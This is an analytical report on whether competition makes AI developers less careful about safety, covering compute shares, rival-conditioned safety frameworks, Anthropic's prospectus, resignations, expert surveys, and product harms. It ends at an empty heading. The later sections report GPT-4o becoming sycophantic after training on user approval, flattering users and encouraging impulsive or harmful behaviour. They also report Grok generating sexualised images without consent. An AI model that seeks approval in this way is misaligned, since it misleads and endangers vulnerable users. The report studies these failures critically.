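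The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether developers should take that power from customers or from capability research. Cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. The timetable for new capabilities doesn't change if the power comes from customers instead. With Gan's baseline numbers, taking it from customers and concentrating the safety work early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers that chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on an assumed link between computing power and safety that nobody has measured.

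OpenAI's own data show how easily computing power can shift from one model to others. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model, which it thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week. Use by other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up for about 85 percent of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the displaced computing went to safety work. Limiting work on one dangerous model can still be worthwhile, but it slows a company's research much less than the fall in that model's computing power suggests.

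Outsiders can count publications to estimate how much of AI companies' research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of companies' published research into safety, capabilities and other work. Titles do not show how many people or chips each item took, and a blog post on a company's front page is hard to compare with an entry in an index of papers.

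The staffing figures are also hard to interpret. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were still there. During the later dispute between Musk and Altman, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, described several teams that together employ about 200 people on safety, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Both numbers may be right, because Kolter included people who build guardrails and write rules for the models' behaviour, while Kokotajlo meant those who worried about much more powerful systems. Neither shows whether safety staffing has grown as fast as the rest of the company.

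OpenAI has also put safety and research under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* treats this as a loss of independence. That risk is real, because a manager responsible for progress may be reluctant to let a safety team stop it. But the arrangement could also involve safety staff earlier, and OpenAI says it has moved their work deeper into the development of its models. To judge the effect, outsiders would need to know how often safety staff objected and what happened next.

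### Outside scores

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, is one of several groups that grade AI companies. It asks a panel of experts to assess their safety practices. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI that humans cannot control.

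In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent. The scores cover only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret, so the scores measure openness at least as much as safety. OpenAI came first about a year after its Superalignment team lost the chips it had been promised, which is a reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety.

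Anthropic now publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the part of the February 2026 report about AI that automates AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and broad questions. METR could identify these weaknesses only because Anthropic had written its argument down and let someone else examine it. Most developers in the Future of Life Institute's index have not done this to the same extent.

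### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies have rewritten theirs to take account of competitors.

| | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
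| **OpenAI** | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| **Anthropic** | September 2023: pause the training of more powerful models if the necessary safeguards are not ready | February 2026: delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |

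Under its 2025 clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed before it relaxes anything, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's change was less sudden than it looks in the table. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, it had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. The 2026 version moved the comparison with rivals into the main commitment, which Axios quotes in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*: Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

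OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the opposite kind of promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong's terms, this promise lowers enmity, because OpenAI would help such a rival instead of hurrying to beat it. But OpenAI decides which rivals are trustworthy and how close they are, so no rival can count on its help. OpenAI would also have to explain to its investors why it was helping a rival, while still owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power.

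A clause like OpenAI's of 2025 resembles the strategy of copying an opponent's last move in Han's model. This works well when each side can see what the other does. Suppose that two companies each match the safeguards they can see at the other, and that a tenth of all safeguards are invisible from outside. If both start with 100 safeguards, the first to adjust drops to 90, the other drops to 81, and after seven adjustments the number is below half of where it began, though neither company wanted this. OpenAI's conditions should slow such a decline, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them.

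Whether the clause applies also depends on the least careful developer in the world. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A capability that OpenAI considers high-risk today could therefore be available without safeguards within a year or so. If that is enough to relax the requirements, each strict standard may last only until a careless developer catches up.

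A second unsafe release adds more risk for some dangers than for others. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one model, so a second one with the same abilities may add little risk. But each company that could lose control of its systems adds to the risk of an accident. If two companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, nearly double the risk from one company alone. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better excuse for dropping filters against misuse than for running agents without proper containment.

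Anthropic's clause is also weak because it requires delay only when the company has a significant lead. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch AI's capability index. By that measure, the clause would require no delay, however dangerous the next model was. Anthropic might define a significant lead differently, or have stronger models in-house. It has also shown more restraint than the clause requires. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) mentions a six-week delay to the early training of Anthropic's new frontier models.

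### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic defended the 2026 change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but Gan's model of three racing firms only partly supports it. In that model, one firm's slowdown still made a catastrophe less likely, though by much less than a common rule would.

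Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies created the race by holding up regulation for years. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. He singled out Anthropic because it had talked most about safety. His argument is persuasive about companies that lobbied against binding rules, but it doesn't address what a developer should do once the race is under way without those rules.

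Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, also offers a more general defence of rewriting safety frameworks, which he compares to early versions of a product. He argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments, find the faults and revise them quickly. He also argues that critics should pay less attention to gaps in the reasoning and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they leave open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. His defence fits the clauses about rivals less well than it fits a company replacing a test it has found useless, because a competitor's release does not make a developer's own model any safer.

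OpenAI's latest revisions have been stricter. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the first evidence of Astra's abilities, it began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and said it would extend its framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a reversal of roles, since Anthropic said that same month that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The companies were still competing at the time, so competition does not force companies to weaken their frameworks. Each company could decide for itself what the new evidence required.

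OpenAI now argues against leaving the decision to each developer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants frameworks like these to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had to make its safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that they proposed shared limits, so that a developer who takes more precautions would not fall behind. They didn't say how anyone would enforce the limits. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published.

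The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce at least one of OpenAI's promises. They obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. This promise does not depend on what rivals do. However, the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a director who believes that OpenAI is the safest company to build AGI could cite the mission to argue for building it faster.

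### Other explanations for shorter tests

The record fits the claim that competition makes developers less careful, but much of the record would look similar without competition. Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". Frequent releases tend to be smaller, and a small update may need less testing. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of tests and now releases ten, each after one week of tests. Its testing time has fallen by 96 percent per release but by 62 percent per year, and automation might make up for part of the loss.

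The faster schedule may itself be a result of competition. Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive its customers' usage and that releasing them continuously is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Automation also doesn't explain why the Financial Times' sources found the tests less thorough, or why outside testers have to share a capped connection. Rising costs might explain both. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw, which a realistic hacking test would need, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Testers would have to pay that even if there were only one AI developer.

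All frontier developers have rivals, and the closest thing to one without them is OpenAI in its early years. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT had started the commercial race, and released it in March 2023. By 2025, when Google and Anthropic were close behind, OpenAI's testing was much shorter. But by then it also had hundreds of millions of users, new testing tools and a faster release schedule, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to its rivals.

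OpenAI reacted more directly to a competitor in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests. Ten current and former employees told The Irish Times, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), that the company had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind the chatbot. Chen disputed this, saying that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment. Even if the employees are right, they described cuts to experimental research in general, which a company can make without shortening its safety tests.

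The grades also have more than one possible explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grades and lead the market, while xAI, Meta and DeepSeek did worse and are further behind. Trailing companies may take more risks to catch up, as some of the models predict. But a leading company can more easily afford safety staff, and it has more customers to lose.

The most informative comparison may be between OpenAI before and after July 2026, because the company had the same rivals in both periods. Until the Hugging Face incident, it monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. A few weeks after the incident, it required monitoring for all such training and testing of its stronger models, although this took roughly a fifth more inference. OpenAI could therefore have required this monitoring earlier, despite the competition,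 but did not. Rivalry may be the reason, or its staff may have misjudged which runs were dangerous, as OpenAI's own account implies.

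## What prospectuses, departing employees and surveys say

Companies and their employees can sometimes explain why a test was short or a safeguard was missing. An explanation deserves more weight if the speaker would be punished for lying or gives something up by speaking. That risk or sacrifice shows that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong.

### Why lawyers fill a prospectus with risks

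Anthropic gave its fullest account of its own incentives on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A prospectus is more reliable than a speech or a blog post because a company that sells shares to the public must describe what could reduce their value, and investors can sue if it misstates or omits something important.

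The threat of lawsuits also encourages padding. Investors can hardly complain about a danger they read about before buying, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. A warning that something "could" happen also doesn't show whether it already has. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public. The 93 pages in Anthropic's 335-page filing cover the loss of key staff and local opposition to data centres as well as threats to humanity's existence.

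Wang and Soni (2026) point out in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June, used about 38 of 277 pages for risks. That is about half the proportion in Anthropic's filing, even though SpaceX also had rockets and satellites to cover. But page counts may reflect the habits of two law firms. The wording is more informative, especially where it departs from standard language. Few companies, if any, had told investors before that their technology might contribute to human extinction, so Anthropic's lawyers could not have copied that warning from a template.

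### What Anthropic told investors about speed and safety

According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals. This is the trade-off in Armstrong's model. However, a careful lawyer would include such a warning even if safety work had never slowed Anthropic down, and some customers may see it as a point in the company's favor.

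Anthropic's plans for automating its own research provide stronger evidence. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, says this is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Yet Anthropic also warns investors that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any further steps to apply to the whole industry.

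Anthropic also has a financial reason to hurry. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter covered by its IPO filing. A six-month delay would put a smaller share of sales at risk, because many customers switch to the newest Claude simply because it is available and would otherwise have stayed with the previous one. The loss would depend on how many customers left for a rival. In 2025 nearly a quarter of revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), so the loss could depend heavily on a few customers' decisions.

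Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has at least $417 billion in computing commitments that it must pay regardless of business conditions, and that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double the sum. Anthropic's customers, however, mostly pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could therefore strain its finances and increase the risk of default.

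Fixed costs make a delay more expensive. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 89, which gives it a margin of 11 percent, the adjusted figure that Mowshowitz cites for Anthropic's third quarter. If all its costs are fixed, losing 11 percent of its revenue wipes out the profit. If half of them fall in line with sales, the same loss leaves a profit of about 5. This gives Anthropic a reason to avoid delay, though it has enough cash to survive a bad quarter. A delay would also make some safety research cheaper, since the research could use idle chips that Anthropic has to pay for anyway.

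Anthropic was less definite about the financial return on safety work. In the draft that Wang and Soni read, it called the work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive researchers and safety. In the same draft, it said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Both statements can be true if customers pay for the safety they notice, as in Tsoy's model, but not for protection against a catastrophe.

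### Harm that the company would not pay for

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An accident at Anthropic would presumably hurt its rivals in the same way, and a firm that considers only its own profits ignores their losses, as the firms in Gan's model do.

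CBS News also quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Once a company is bankrupt, further damage costs its shareholders nothing, so the fear of being sued is a weak restraint on the largest risks, though it works better for smaller ones. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a warning that Anthropic may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", a cost of haste that Anthropic would bear itself.

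### Did the warnings cost Anthropic anything?

David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors accepted, and the shares opened 34 percent above their offer price on 19 November, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports. The shares might have risen further without the warnings, but Anthropic's candour did it no obvious harm.

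Some readers suspect that Anthropic's filing exaggerates the danger to advertise how powerful the product is. Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that the filing treats extinction briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, who owns part of Anthropic and gains if others buy shares, also played down the warnings. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* quotes him saying in September that people were "just reacting to a draft".

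Anthropic's conduct that month could also be read in more than one way. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the slowdown should apply to models able to fully automate AI research, not to current ones. The distinction is reasonable if such models are the main danger, but it also exempts every product Anthropic had on sale.

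### Employees who resign

Jan Leike was an early example of an insider who blamed commercial priorities when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He had helped lead Superalignment, a team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

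Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor that recruits researchers partly on its reputation for safety, so he stood to gain from the contrast. But he made a specific claim about resources, and people who later told Fortune about rejected requests for chips gave a similar account, though they knew the same team and may have shared its grievances. Altman's reply is useful because he had every reason to deny the charge, but he conceded only that more safety work was needed, not that products had displaced it.

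Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, according to Dagens PS. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her but that some of this might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares.

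Hall's suspicion applies better to a company's statements than to Coxon's. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested, that is, before the shares promised to him became his. An employee who is granted $4 million of shares over four years and leaves after one gives up $3 million, and few people would do that to advertise a former employer. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere. But his charge concerns the whole industry, whose direction outsiders can judge almost as well as he can. A departing employee adds most by describing a particular decision, such as a test that managers cut short, because others can then check it.

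Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he spoke, so he risked annoying his employer, though his estimate matches warnings that Anthropic itself publishes. His estimate concerns how dangerous AI is, not how much of the danger comes from competition, so someone could hold the same view of a project with no rivals.

Resignations can't show how common such worries are among AI company employees. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. The most worried may be the most likely to leave, but others who are just as worried may stay because they think they can do more good from inside. Some may keep quiet for financial reasons.

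### What employees lose by speaking

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision embarrassed him. The company then released former employees from the promise.

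Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses into some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

Such terms distort the record even if a company never enforces them, because outsiders can't tell whether former employees are silent because they are satisfied or because of the terms. Before Piper's report, anyone who counted public complaints from former OpenAI staff would probably have underestimated how many had complaints. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, gives some idea of how employment affects people's willingness to speak publicly. Its 13 signatories, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to create anonymous channels for it. All four who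 still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, compared with two of the seven who had left.

The law now protects some of these people. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain managers, but it doesn't protect staff who post about those dangers on X.

Owning shares also influences when people speak. Khaleej Times expected Anthropic's listing to create thousands of paper millionaires, and the company's seven founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, which gives them a reason to avoid a dispute with the company during that time. A researcher who has sold can afford to leave and talk, so a rise in resignations in 2027 might mean only that more people could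 afford to resign. Founders lose the most if the shares fall, but their special voting rights mean they have the least reason to fear an employer.

### What 272 experts rated

Outside experts have less money at stake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds, so they can correct misunderstandings without deferring to a famous colleague. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed them all.

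The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but each rated the severity of only those they claimed expertise in. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something such as democracy. One scenario assumed that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and another assumed that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

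Competition among developers or states scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity under the first scenario, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts' average probabilities of catastrophe were:

| | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% |
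| **Centralisation of power** | 18.0% | 11% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 16.6% | 7% |

The estimate for competition is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6 percent. It fell to 7 percent when the experts imagined safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks which start high have more room to fall, but centralisation of power started slightly higher and fell less, so the experts seem to have thought competition easier to control than some other risks. However, nobody told them which safeguards to imagine, and an expert who pictured a binding international limit would naturally give a lower figure than one who pictured voluntary audits.

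Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts were rating the harm from that effect, not testing whether competition makes developers careless. The four probabilities can't be added together, because one catastrophe could involve several of the risks.

The panel disagreed most about extreme outcomes. Typical severity scores clustered around "substantial" harm, but experts gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. When everyone on the panel chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent. Those who consider themselves experts on competition may understand it better than the others, or they may have chosen the subject because it already worried them.

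Selection affects all of the study's results, since 20 percent of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they used a much higher threshold for catastrophe than the survey did, around 800 million deaths, so the difference in estimates doesn't by itself show that the surveyed experts were alarmist.

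A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, including people who build AI as well as those who study its risks. They broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so wanting more safety research does not always mean wanting a slowdown. The survey dates from 2023, before most of the events that now shape the debate.

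### How independent the three kinds of testimony are

Anthropic's prospectus, the departing researchers and the Delphi panel all support the view that competition makes it harder for developers to be cautious. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently. Coxon and Hubinger both worked for the company that wrote the prospectus. Saeri and colleagues cite Armstrong's model to explain why developers face pressure against precaution, and one of their many co-authors is The Anh Han, whose game of SAFE and UNSAFE moves leads to a similar conclusion. Some of the experts may therefore have been repeating the theory rather than testing it.

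None of this testimony can show how much more careful a developer would have been without rivals. Employees have only seen their company when it had rivals, and Anthropic's lawyers had no reason to estimate the difference. Dated internal records would help more, especially if they showed what a developer knew about a danger, who wanted to delay and what reason managers gave for going ahead. Congressional investigators relied on such records to reconstruct Boeing's decisions about the 737 MAX.

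## Products released or kept on sale despite known harm

Lawsuits and journalists have revealed some internal records of this kind for three consumer products: OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok image tool and Meta's chatbots. The records are incomplete, but they give some idea of who warned of a danger, who overruled the warning and what the company wanted at the time.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

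GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. An update that April made it sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses to describe AI that single-mindedly pursues human approval. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later admitted that the chatbot had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the technical cause. During training, a model writes answers, receives scores based on several signals, and becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scores highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

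A small change in the weights given to quality and popularity can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a flattering answer scores 6 for quality and 9 for popularity, while a frank one scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity. With 70 percent of the weight on quality and 30 percent on popularity, the frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. Lowering the weight on quality to 60 percent makes the flattering answer win by 7.2 to 6.8.

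*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI decided to release an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI tested several versions of the update on small groups of users. The version employees called HH did best, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong and was too eager to keep people talking. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

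OpenAI has said that the launch was "the wrong call". It says its testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly report sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored is harder to excuse. Altman had publicly said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and this was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. It remained the default until August, when GPT-5, which flattered users less, replaced it. Some users missed the old model, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to it again. When the company prepared to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, some users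 tried to build their own copies, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### How many people it harmed, and what OpenAI knew

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the April update, according to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The true number of crises is probably higher, because reporters can find only the cases people tell them about. But some of these people might have fallen ill without a chatbot.

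OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't measure the harm GPT-4o did, because OpenAI took the sample after it had released GPT-5 and had no comparable group of people who didn't use ChatGPT.

The company had some warning. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In OpenAI's month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This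 doesn't prove that heavy use caused the trouble, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to be wary of treating heavy use as a sign of success.

In October 2025, after GPT-5 had made ChatGPT safer, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees said he told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Two months later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" over Gemini 3. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that return visits show the product is useful. That may be true for most users, but return visits also include those of people who can't stop using ChatGPT.

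### The lawsuits over self-harm

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In court it denied causing the death and said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Adam died two weeks before the April update that OpenAI later withdrew, so the case concerns GPT-4o without that update.

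Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Altman allegedly did this because he wanted to launch a day before Google presented its own model, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). A California court has put the Raine case and others under one judge as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which included at least 18 suits by June 2026.

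Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June. Eight more states and five sets of private plaintiffs filed suits on 13 and 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, summarise the charge as advertising a product as safe when its design endangered children and other vulnerable people.

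The families were still fighting in San Francisco in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). Rulings so far have dealt with preliminary matters. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April, for example, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its case alongside a separate one on his mother's behalf. OpenAI has a broader defence available. In suits over a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). If courts agreed, plaintiffs could not claim strict product liability and would have to prove carelessness or deception.

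### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 xAI, which then owned the social network X, let X users edit any posted picture by asking its chatbot Grok. Users began asking Grok to undress women and sometimes children, and Grok posted the results as public replies. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times counted about 4.4 million Grok images over the next nine days, up from roughly 300,000 in the nine days before.

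The newspaper estimated conservatively that 41 percent of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that around 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Its total is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women. The group did not examine users' prompts, so its figure includes some pictures that their subjects may have wanted. Even if half were wanted, Grok would still have made well over a million unwanted ones.

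xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025 it had released a "spicy" setting for its video generator, which a journalist at The Verge found would produce topless videos of Taylor Swift, and consumer groups had asked regulators to investigate. In February 2026 The Washington Post reported that xAI had relaxed its rules on sexual material while Musk pressed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. For most of 2025, the newspaper said, only two or three people worked on safety there.

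On 9 January xAI restricted image requests on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to trace, but it also meant xAI was charging for the feature. Five days later the company said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that it was designed to refuse illegal requests. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after these changes, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had often said the person pictured did not consent.

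Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after promises of better safeguards. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. British, Irish and European Union regulators opened investigations, and French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris. The temporary bans put pressure on xAI within days, but a formal investigation can take years, and by then the company may have earned enough to cover any fine.

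### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

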